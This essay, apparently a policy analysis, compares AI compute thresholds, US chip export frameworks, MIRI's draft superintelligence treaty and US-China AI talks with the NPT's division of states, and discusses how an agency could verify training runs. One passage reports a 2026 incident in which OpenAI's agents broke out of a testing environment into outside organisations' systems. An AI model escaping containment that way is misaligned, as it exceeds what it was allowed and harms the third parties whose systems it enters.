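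A compute threshold that nobody adjusts will therefore let latecomers reach today's frontier abilities within a few years without crossing it. The NPT's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states does not weaken over time in this way. A fixed threshold is thus a poor way to keep a class of countries out or to prevent a dangerous ability from being developed. It has to be lowered repeatedly to remain effective, and whoever decides when to lower it has a power over other countries that is not apparent from the threshold itself.

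### Four rules that could use the same number

Governments can attach very different consequences to a threshold, or apply the limit to a country's stock of chips instead of a training run.

| Rule | What it sorts | Can a latecomer cross? | What do those already across keep? | Compared with the 1967 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Training runs | Yes, by filing a report | Only the lead they already had | Unlike it, since anyone can cross at any time |
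| Licence | Training runs, by an official's decision | Only with the licensing body's consent | An advantage, if they control the body or its criteria | Looser on paper, perhaps as firm in practice |
| Ban above a line | Training runs, by size and date | No, unless the line rises | Their existing models, if the ban exempts them | Similar, but the date sorts models |
| Ceiling on chips by country | States | Only if whoever sets the ceiling raises it | A larger supply of chips | Sorts states openly, but by a list that can change |

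The reporting duty does the least to divide countries. A Brazilian company that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP and sells its model in Europe must give EU regulators the same documents as OpenAI, and the rule does not protect OpenAI's lead. The duty could still burden small firms more than large ones, though a firm can outgrow that disadvantage. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, interviewed in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), says start-ups fear registration and testing rules that only large companies can afford.

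Under a licensing system, officials can refuse an applicant. Two developers may face the same threshold and get different decisions, so the system's fairness depends on its criteria, its deadlines and the chance to appeal. Even criteria set in good faith could favour incumbents, because a licensing body might reasonably ask for evidence that an applicant has handled powerful models safely, which only companies that already have such models could supply.

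A ban on training above a compute threshold would treat all countries' future training runs alike. But it would preserve the leading countries' existing advantage, much as the NPT did, unless they also had to stop using the models they had already trained above the threshold. Some proposals try to avoid favouring any country by reserving large training runs for a shared laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two such plans, with thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, above which only an international institution could develop models. Countries would then be equal to the extent that they had an equal say in the laboratory.

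*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and openly borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The two treaties are an odd pair of models for a compute cap, because only the NPT has a privileged class of states.

### The American framework that put countries in tiers

Limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy nearly took effect in 2025. In January, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. The United States and eighteen partners, in the top tier, would have faced few limits. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where each could have bought the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through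 2027, with more available to approved companies and to governments that reached agreements with Washington. Countries in the bottom tier, including China and Russia, could have expected to get almost none.

The middle tier's ceiling still allowed a large training run. Fifty thousand H100s running at half their rated speed for three months perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train a model above the old American reporting threshold. But a country would have had to use its whole allowance on that one project, and any other developer, university or hospital that wanted the chips would have had to wait. Developers in the top tier were not limited by a national allowance.

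This rule sorted states directly, but by a different test from the NPT's. Most top-tier countries had no frontier AI developer, so their position came from their relations with Washington rather than from anything they had built. American officials could also move a country between tiers by amending a regulation. This made the tiers much less permanent than the NPT's classes, but also less dependable, because a middle-tier country could have lost its place after one American election.

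Su and Jia object to the bottom of this structure. They describe the framework as a total embargo on China, Russia and North Korea, covering high-end chips, model weights and cloud computing. They say it used the old arms-control method of dividing the world into camps to build a "technology blockade circle" (科技封锁圈) around America's main competitors, and they cite DeepSeek as a sign that such blockades backfire. Their Chinese name for the framework translates "diffusion" as *kuosan*, which also means "proliferation", so a Chinese reader could take it as a framework on AI proliferation.

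Their criticism leaves out the middle tier, where their worry about latecomers applies best, because those countries were not Washington's adversaries but would still have faced a ceiling. They also write as though the policy had already backfired, but it never took effect. According to the trade-risk company Kharon, the Commerce Department scrapped it 48 hours before companies would have had to comply. Cai is more careful about the general effects of American pressure. She says that a forcing effect on Chinese AI "is possible, but it is not automatic", and that the gap could become entrenched if China responds only with duplicated projects and low-grade substitutes.

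### What Washington did instead

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported in May that a replacement for the framework would follow "in the future". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US Government Accountability Office later accepted that the Commerce Department had only planned to rescind the framework, so the text stayed in the federal regulations while officials declined to enforce it. In February 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a final rule to remove parts of it. The bureau withdrew that rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

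BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China and Macau. The buyer must show adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie connects the change with a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States. China, which was in the framework's bottom tier, thus gained a conditional route to better chips within a year, whereas a country that missed the NPT's cutoff date cannot gain nuclear-weapon status under the treaty.

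Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University give the fullest Chinese account of the replacement that Washington considered. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), which they wrote, draws on press reports of a leaked draft that graded purchases by size instead of grading countries:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a limited exemption, probably with checks on who they were and how they used the chips.
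- Larger buyers would have needed American approval before seeking a licence, and might have had to disclose their business model and customers.
- For more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a matching investment in American AI.

Unlike the 2025 tiers, this scale would have let a latecomer rise by paying, though it might have had to pay a great deal. Yao and Li point to the United Arab Emirates, which promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade and accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment. Few latecomers could offer anything similar. American companies building at home would have needed no export licence, so the United States would have kept its advantage however many foreign buyers qualified.

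The paper, which does not mention the NPT, concludes that Washington is making itself a gatekeeper for high-end computing. Some Americans shared this suspicion. Saif Khan, a former Biden official quoted in the paper, thought the worldwide licence requirement could look like a bargaining tool to use on allies.

Three days after the bureau withdrew the draft in March, American companies were called on to form consortia and export complete packages of chips, models and security measures. This programme has no cap per country. A country that buys a package may get capable AI quickly, but Yao and Li expect it to become more dependent on American rules in the process.

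### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts from a different worry. They want to stop everyone, the leaders included, from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their limits are much stricter than European or former American ones:

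| Activity | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free of reports and approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs a report in advance and written approval, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as some medical systems |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
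| Clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

Scher and colleagues chose the hardware limit to support the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size could hardly complete a banned run. Several companies have already trained models with more compute than the ban would allow. Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 200-billion-parameter model in the worked example would be eighteen times over the limit.

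None of these limits names a country, but the draft sets a cutoff date, treating models trained before the agreement enters into force differently from later ones. Between 50 and 100 models were already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can recall models whose weights are public. This is a good argument for exempting open models, but not closed ones, which their owners could switch off. The draft lets owners keep those too, to preserve the benefits of current AI.

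The advantage could last a long time. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the proposed limit. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, it would take a little under six years before a latecomer could match Grok 4 within the limit. But the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, to prevent small training runs from becoming dangerous. A country without a large model of its own would therefore stay behind for as long as the agreement worked as intended, which its drafters say might be decades.

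An old model differs from a nuclear arsenal in ways that matter to a latecomer. Its owner could sell access to it abroad, and many old models are free to download. The owner also could not improve it much, so the leaders would keep their present lead but give up their future one. By contrast, no article of the NPT stops a recognised nuclear-weapon state from modernising its weapons.

The exemption would also encourage the rush that Su and Jia fear, since a company could hurry to finish its largest training run before the agreement started. Negotiators could remove much of the reason to rush by exempting no closed models, but that would seriously harm people who already depend on those models.

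### Who would move the line

The draft's institutions divide states much more clearly than its numerical limits do. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they may "perhaps ultimately" be the only members. Each could veto changes that the technical staff proposed. In an emergency, the staff's director could alter a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could invite other countries to take part in discussions.

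A Brazilian university planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom could refuse. An American company would need the same two approvals, so the United States and China would restrain each other, but no Brazilian inspector would have a say. Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies, and argue that an agreement few parties can modify will adapt faster. They are probably right about speed, which is useful in a field where methods improve threefold a year. But the limit for every country would depend on two governments whose own companies had the most to gain or lose from it.

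An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave other countries more influence. It had the same training limits but a council of fifteen, with five seats reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states. All the treaty's members would have elected the other ten, and most decisions would have needed only a majority, with no vetoes. An applicant who received no reply within 30 days could have started training, and its government could have appealed against long delays. The newer text's article on training has no such deadline.

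The older version therefore copied the NPT's list of privileged countries but treated other countries better, because a latecomer worried about permanent exclusion would have more to fear from two vetoes than from five reserved seats out of fifteen.

That earlier draft has a less visible barrier in its rules on chip factories. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval based on the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. A member without a chip industry might therefore never get permission to start one. States that refused to join would be worse off, because they would normally get no AI chips, and if one seemed to be building superintelligence, members could resort to sabotage or even military strikes on its hardware. India, Israel and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons by staying out of the NPT, an option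 this draft is meant to close off.

Scher and colleagues do intend the restrictions to end once researchers have a record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI and governments have dealt with dangers such as misuse. A latecomer can hope for those conditions to be met, whereas it cannot hope to change the NPT's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon status. But it would have no vote on whether the conditions had been met unless the Council expanded. The agreement remains hypothetical, and in the version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still say that the political will for it does not exist.

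### Chinese positions on thresholds

In September 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, recommended a compute threshold for the country's own developers. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* says that China should register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design to maintenance. The framework proposes registration rather than a ban, and it gives no number for the threshold, so it is unclear how many Chinese models it would cover. Laoyaoba's translated story from the same month also said that the Chinese government was considering using computing power to decide which systems needed safeguards.

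The second version of the committee's framework, from September 2025, puts more weight on grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists graded principles among its main additions, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the release statement, which mentions "exploring risk grading methods". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights the framework's call for a system of safety assessments. These would judge a model by what it can do and where people use it, and training compute is at best a rough substitute for either.

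According to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, a company in China must file a generative AI service with the authorities, after a safety assessment, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provincial internet regulator sends the application to the national one, which publishes a list of the services that pass. In practice this is close to a licence, but it depends on the service's audience rather than on compute. A company has to file a modest public chatbot, but might not have to file a far larger model that it keeps for its own research.

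A brief search in Chinese found no author who compares an international limit on training compute with the NPT, and Su and Jia do not discuss such a limit. The search was too small to show that Chinese writers have ignored the subject. The criticism it found, from Su and Jia, Yao and Li, and Cai, concerns American control over chips and does not show that Chinese writers object to every rule based on a number.

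TC260's first framework recommends a threshold for registering AI systems in China. It also lists other countries' export restrictions among the safety risks to AI, because they can cut off chips, software and tools. An international duty to report large training runs would be consistent with both positions, whereas a ceiling on chips set by the United States would be consistent with neither. A worldwide ban on large runs would go well beyond anything the framework recommends.

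## Whether China would be among the privileged or the restricted

An AI agreement modelled on the NPT would have to class China as either privileged or restricted, and there is a reasonable case for each. China has been one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states since it joined in 1992, and it is the world's second AI power. But it is also the main target of American chip controls, and it speaks for developing countries that have little AI of their own. Su and Jia's warning about latecomers fits Malaysia or Brazil in 2026 much better than it fits China.

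### Models, chips and computing power

Judging by its models, China seems to belong among the privileged. The best of them trail the leading closed models by roughly three to eight months, a small gap compared with that facing a country with no frontier developer. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described China's position similarly in May, calling China and the United States "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

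The evidence on computing power is less clear. Klyman and Piliero estimate that China and the United States together account for more than two-thirds of the world's total, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of that is American.

China's access to chips suggests the opposite. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his opinion that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, which were probably "many years behind". Bessent gave no measurement of the gap, and his department helped write the newest chip restrictions. But Nvidia still dominates frontier training in China, which suggests he is right that Chinese chips are behind, though perhaps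 not about how far.

Those restrictions came out on 16 November, three days before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The new rule will hurt Chinese companies that had been training models on advanced chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for American licences, because Washington sees a higher risk of chips reaching China through those countries. The rule also rescinds the Biden administration's worldwide licensing framework, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

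Whether China was privileged or restricted would depend on what the agreement measured. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would protect DeepSeek-V3 along with its American rivals and give China a veto, while the American framework of January 2025 put China in the bottom tier. The two documents appeared only ten months apart, and China's technical ability hardly explains the difference.

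### Where the World Bank figures put China

The November essay in Qiushi cites World Bank figures to support its complaint about inequality. Qing Yuan writes that "a few developed countries" (少数发达国家) hold 87 per cent of large AI models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital, and adds that most developing countries are in effect outside AI development.

The essay does not identify the World Bank publication behind its figures, the year they describe or the group that includes China. China calls itself a developing country, so a reader of the Party's journal would assume that it is not one of the few. The World Bank usually groups economies by income per head, and for decades it placed China below the high-income group. China's models are therefore probably counted in the remaining 13 per cent, though only the Bank's own list of countries could confirm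 this.

If the Bank counted China as a developing country, the figures don't show the gap that matters most here, which is between China and other developing countries. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers accounted for ten of the developing countries' thirteen percentage points. All the other developing countries would then share three. The Qiushi essay would be right that most developing countries are shut out, but China would be the main exception. If the Bank instead counted China as a developed country, Qing Yuan would be using China's success as evidence of an unfair distribution.

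A count of models is also a weak measure of rank, because a small research model counts as much as a system near the frontier. Venture capital is an odd measure for China because the state pays for much of the country's AI infrastructure. Although the figures are good evidence that poor countries lack AI, they are weak evidence of which class China would join.

### The talks of 2026

China and the United States spent much of 2026 arranging to talk about AI as equals. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua recalls an earlier round in Geneva in May 2024, followed that November by Xi and President Biden's agreement that humans must keep control of the use of nuclear weapons.

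China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) nevertheless describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

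The two governments used different terms when they announced these results. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use the term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". More seriously, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

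Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

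The same difference appeared in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarises Trump's position as a warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. The official Chinese account on Guangming Online, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no such agreement.

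None of these measures gives China a privilege over third countries. An incident channel does not restrict Brazil, for example, and a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions restricts only the countries that make it. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the presidents to meet for a fourth time in Miami in December, with chip controls still in dispute.

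### How a pact between two powers could create a class

The talks could still lead to a privileged group. The two governments might agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them, set limits that would not apply to their own existing systems, and then ask everyone else to accept the limits. China would have helped write these rules, whereas in 1968 it denounced the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted.

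Other countries would find such rules hard to refuse, because China is now the alternative to the United States. The present rivalry puts latecomers in an awkward position, but it also gives them a second supplier. A government that cannot get American chips may be able to buy Chinese ones, and it can download Chinese models. If Beijing joined Washington in restricting both, that government would have almost no other source.

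Chinese scholars who favour working with Washington mostly want much more limited cooperation. CISS published five of them in June 2026 in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("The Development, Application and Governance of AI in China and the United States"). Xiao Qian argues that governments increasingly struggle to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, so each might treat the other's accident as hostile. She wants the two countries to report major incidents to each other and discuss how to test models.

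Qi Haotian would keep an incident channel even narrower. He thinks it should establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, how far it extends and whether it is spreading, and leave blame for later. Each side would send a short standard message giving the time of the event, the sectors affected, any signs of deception, the sender's confidence about the source and the steps taken to contain the event.

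Dong Ting, a research fellow at CISS, wants a similar pause when a fake video threatens to cause a crisis. She notes that during the Cuban missile crisis the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Dong writes that the hotline that followed in 1963 resolved none of the Cold War's basic disputes but gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react.

A 2026 incident showed what such a channel might be used for. OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the internal systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) expects that Beijing would want a quick explanation if the next accidental victim were Chinese. He prefers a series of narrow agreements, partly because the two governments do not yet agree on which AI risks are most serious.

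Sun's proposal is closer to a club of nuclear powers. He suggests extending the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, naming Britain, France and Russia, the other three nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. Qi likewise lists "the five" and "the five plus", alongside the UN, among the forums that could discuss military AI. Sun's rule would not restrict countries without nuclear weapons, since they have no nuclear launch decisions to delegate to AI. But the same five governments would get used to settling AI questions among themselves.

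Sun denies that he wants a "G2", a world run by two powers. He says that no global rules for AI can work without China and the United States, and that the two could set an example by moving first. He would also take the principle to the UN. This is a fair answer if other governments can change what the two have agreed. Sun does not say whether they could, and countries asked to follow an example may have little chance to change the terms.

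Su and Jia object to great powers making rules without everyone else. Their objection applies strongly to a treaty council in which two governments can veto each other and no other government has a vote, but it applies little to a hotline between those two, because only they need to design it.

In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), Yao Xu and his team at Fudan University also reject "a closed rule system defined by a small number of countries" and want an open network of cooperation. They write that great-power competition over chips, models and standards narrows the choices of smaller states. They are criticising rivalry, but a closed agreement between the rivals would narrow those choices too.

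Other Chinese commentators distrust Washington's motives more than the format. According to Asia Times (2026), several said before the September summit that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected American controls to tighten whatever the talks produced, and the controls did tighten two months later. Fudan University was more hopeful in its commentary on the May summit and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

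### How other developing countries see China's role

Developing countries' use of Chinese AI is easier to establish than their views of China as a spokesman. In Malaysia, Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national platform has adapted open models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Yao presents this as a "sovereign" system under Malaysian control. WAICO's 38 signatories are further evidence that many governments find China useful.

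Governments that find Chinese AI useful may still not trust it, and the same report describes some that want AI of their own. India is building datasets in more than 22 languages and supporting a domestic developer, Sarvam AI. Brazil plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI over four years, and President Lula has repeatedly attacked the big technology companies' monopoly. Neither policy singles out China, but governments that dislike depending on a few American companies have good reason to be careful about depending on Chinese ones.

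The Express Tribune asks whether countries will own AI or rent it. Chinese open models come closer to ownership than an American subscription does, because no supplier can take back weights that a country has already downloaded. The country still depends on suppliers for chips, repairs and newer models, and a ministry that builds everything on Huawei hardware will need Huawei for years.

Closeness to China also has disadvantages. Brazil and Indonesia helped to found WAICO, and companies in both now need American licences for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion to China. The licence rule is not a punishment for joining, and it also covers Singapore, which is not a Chinese client. But Brazil's and Indonesia's access to chips now depends partly on what Washington thinks Chinese companies might do there, so a contest between two stronger countries has left them more restricted.

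The nuclear record suggests that developing countries do not automatically accept China as one of their own. Ashtakala writes that some members of the Non-Aligned Movement have expressed concern about the growth of China's nuclear arsenal, even though Beijing echoes the movement's positions. This is fairly weak evidence, because she does not name those members and wants Washington to exploit the disagreement. It is still what one would expect if developing countries judged China by its arsenal as well as its speeches.

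### Whether the objection would fade once China was inside

A sceptic may suspect that China objects to exclusion only while it expects to be excluded. The NPT is the best precedent, and it partly supports this suspicion.

China still complained after joining the treaty, as its diplomat did at the Vienna dinner in 1992. If Burk was right that Beijing feared opposing most developing countries, it still had that motive as a member.

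But the target of China's criticism changed, and Beijing now defends the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states that it once called unequal. It also asks other recognised nuclear states for commitments it has not fully met itself. Ashtakala notes that China supports the treaty banning all nuclear tests but has not ratified it, and has restricted data from monitoring stations on its territory. China still uses the language of the excluded states, saying that Washington and Moscow have the "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament, while keeping its own weapons.

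Applied to AI, this precedent suggests that Beijing would keep talking about fairness from inside a privileged group but do little to open the group to others. This prediction rests on a single case, which also differs from AI in how China would gain its privilege. China had tested a nuclear bomb before the treaty existed, so it already qualified for nuclear-weapon status under the treaty's terms, whereas it would have to bargain for any AI privilege.

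The 2026 talks do not yet test the prediction. Chinese complaints continued during the talks. The *People's Daily* attacked a monopoly of great powers in September, and Qing Yuan's essay condemned closed clubs three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But the talks were not giving China an exemption, and it was losing access to chips. A country in that position would complain whether its objection was principled or selfish.

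Testing the sceptic's claim properly would require offering China a privileged position. Suppose Washington proposed an agreement that capped other countries' training runs, gave itself and Beijing a veto each and ended chip controls between the two. The sceptic would be right if Beijing signed and stopped asking for every country's equal right to develop AI, and wrong if it refused to sign until other countries had the same exemption or a vote on the limits. A refusal without such demands would prove little, because Beijing might distrust the inspections or doubt that the next American president would keep to the agreement.

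China might also not value privileged status very highly. Lu Chuanying argues that the United States concentrates on ever more powerful models, while China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through industry and public services. If he is right, Beijing would care more about chips and foreign customers than about a reserved right to train enormous models, and it might defend open access out of self-interest.

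Trump's dislike of global regulation makes such an offer unlikely soon, so an earlier sign may come from how China handles its own models. China gives up fairly little by publishing them while American companies have better closed ones. It would give up much more if a Chinese laboratory took the lead. If Beijing then let Chinese companies use the leading model but kept it from Malaysia and Brazil, without showing that foreign users were more dangerous, it would be doing what it accuses Washington of doing. If it let the developer publish the model, or withheld it at home and abroad under the same safety rule, it would have upheld its objection to exclusion even when it had something to lose.

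## What an agency could inspect and what restricted states would receive

An AI agreement that limited what countries may build would need a way to check compliance, and the countries it restricted would expect something in return. The NPT is a precedent for both. Its inspectors treat nuclear and non-nuclear states very differently, and its members still argue over whether non-nuclear states have received the peaceful nuclear technology that Article IV promised them.

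### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

The type of safeguards agreement a country has with the IAEA depends on its status under the treaty, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Non-nuclear-weapon states have comprehensive agreements, which Article III requires. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not members of the treaty, have agreements that cover only particular facilities or materials.

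Under a voluntary offer, the state decides which facilities to put forward and the IAEA decides which of those to inspect, as Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* explains. China was the last of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to offer any. Its delegate surprised the agency's general conference in September 1985 by promising to open some civilian plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says 30 facilities are now on offer, including power reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a reactor fuel production line. China was also the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access.

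The IAEA takes up few of these offers. It applied safeguards at ten selected facilities across all five recognised states in 2024, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. China alone says it has offered three times as many. An inspector who confirms that a Chinese reactor's fuel is still in civilian use learns little of military importance, because the treaty lets China make bombs from other material. Voluntary-offer agreements also let the state withdraw material from safeguards. China has therefore done more than the treaty requires, but its burden is far lighter than the one a comprehensive agreement places on Brazil.

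Even comprehensive agreements leave some doubt. In 2024, 137 non-nuclear states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, and in 61 it was assessing whether any undeclared material existed. For 31 states without the protocol, the IAEA could conclude only that their declared material was in peaceful use. It could reach no conclusion about another 15, because they still use an early, simplified arrangement for countries with very little nuclear material. An AI agency that exempted small users might have the same trouble later, as better methods let those users do more with the same chips.

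### What inspectors would count

Nuclear inspectors work partly like auditors. They compare the material a plant should have with the material they can measure:

Missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 210 kg, so if inspectors measure 209 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Measurements are never exact, so inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the difference. They pay particular attention to anything approaching 8 kg, the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

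The same calculation works well for chips, which an inspector can count exactly. A company that starts with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, buys 2,000 more and scraps 500 should have 11,500. If inspectors find 11,480, then 20 are missing, which is more than the 16 that MIRI would allow in an unmonitored cluster.

But chips can be used for forbidden work without leaving their racks. Running at half their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the company's records account for 90 per cent of those operations, which would satisfy most auditors, the remaining 1.3 × 10²⁴ could still have gone to a training run larger than MIRI's proposed ban would allow.

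One way to check a training run is to have the developer save a copy of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training between one copy and the next, and sees whether the results match. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the inspector repeats n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the intervals were falsified and the inspector repeated 60, the chance of catching at least one falsified interval would be about 95 per cent. The inspector could do this on the developer's premises, so the model would never leave the building. This method checks whether the developer reported a declared run honestly, but it cannot reveal undeclared runs, which the agency would have to detect by finding the chips.

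An agency would probably need several kinds of check, because each misses something and exposes a different secret. The entries below are inferences from how AI developers work.

| What the agency checks | How | What it could miss | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Matching serial numbers with sales records | What the chips are computing | A country's total computing power, and any smuggled chips |
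| Data centres | Visits, and records of electricity use | Small or hidden sites | Sites that also serve the armed forces |
| Training runs | Logs, saved copies and repeated intervals | Runs on undeclared chips | Training methods, data and the model itself |
| Finished models | Tasks that testers give the model | Abilities the tests fail to bring out, and models kept secret | Unreleased abilities, such as finding software flaws |

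Model tests, such as those of Kimi K3, are the least intrusive form of inspection because a tester can query a model without seeing its weights. Checking a training run is the most intrusive because the logs contain much of what a rival company would want to copy.

China may have a good reason of its own to refuse a chip count, even if it has no forbidden training run to hide. If reports of large-scale smuggling are right, an honest inventory of Chinese data centres would show the US government which chips had arrived despite its export controls, and perhaps through whom. An agreement could avoid this problem by pardoning past purchases or by letting the agency withhold serial numbers from its member governments.

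### What Beijing has said about verification

Chinese officials have described in some detail the kind of inspection they accept for nuclear weapons, but applying their principles to AI is an inference.

The Foreign Ministry wants verification of nuclear disarmament to be balanced and non-discriminatory. It also says verification should not develop separately from specific treaties, and it opposes a single template for all treaties. By that reasoning, Beijing would want to settle the rules on AI before it agreed to an inspectorate. The November essay in Qiushi similarly objected to a single template for regulating AI.

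The ministry is less accommodating about nuclear transparency, which it says should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances. It also says that disclosing some states' sensitive information can do harm. A commentary in China Daily similarly treats transparency as more a matter of adopting policies that reduce the role of nuclear weapons than of revealing sensitive data. This is a natural position for the weaker side in an arms competition, because publishing exact numbers would reveal its weaknesses. China is also weaker in advanced chips. But inspectors have nothing to measure when a country promises to use its AI in a certain way, or never to use nuclear weapons first.

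The clearest statement on who should control the inspectors concerns AUKUS, under which the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Shen told the NPT review conference in May that all IAEA members should take part in deciding the safeguards for these submarines, and should decide by consensus, which would allow any member, including China, to block an arrangement. In the same speech he supported comprehensive safeguards agreements for all non-nuclear states and asked for closer verification of Japan's sensitive nuclear materials. Beijing evidently has no general objection to intrusive inspection of other countries.

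Washington and Beijing would probably also disagree about the UN's role in an AI inspectorate. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) found that the two governments' policy statements differ on whether multilateral bodies such as the UN should establish and oversee AI rules.

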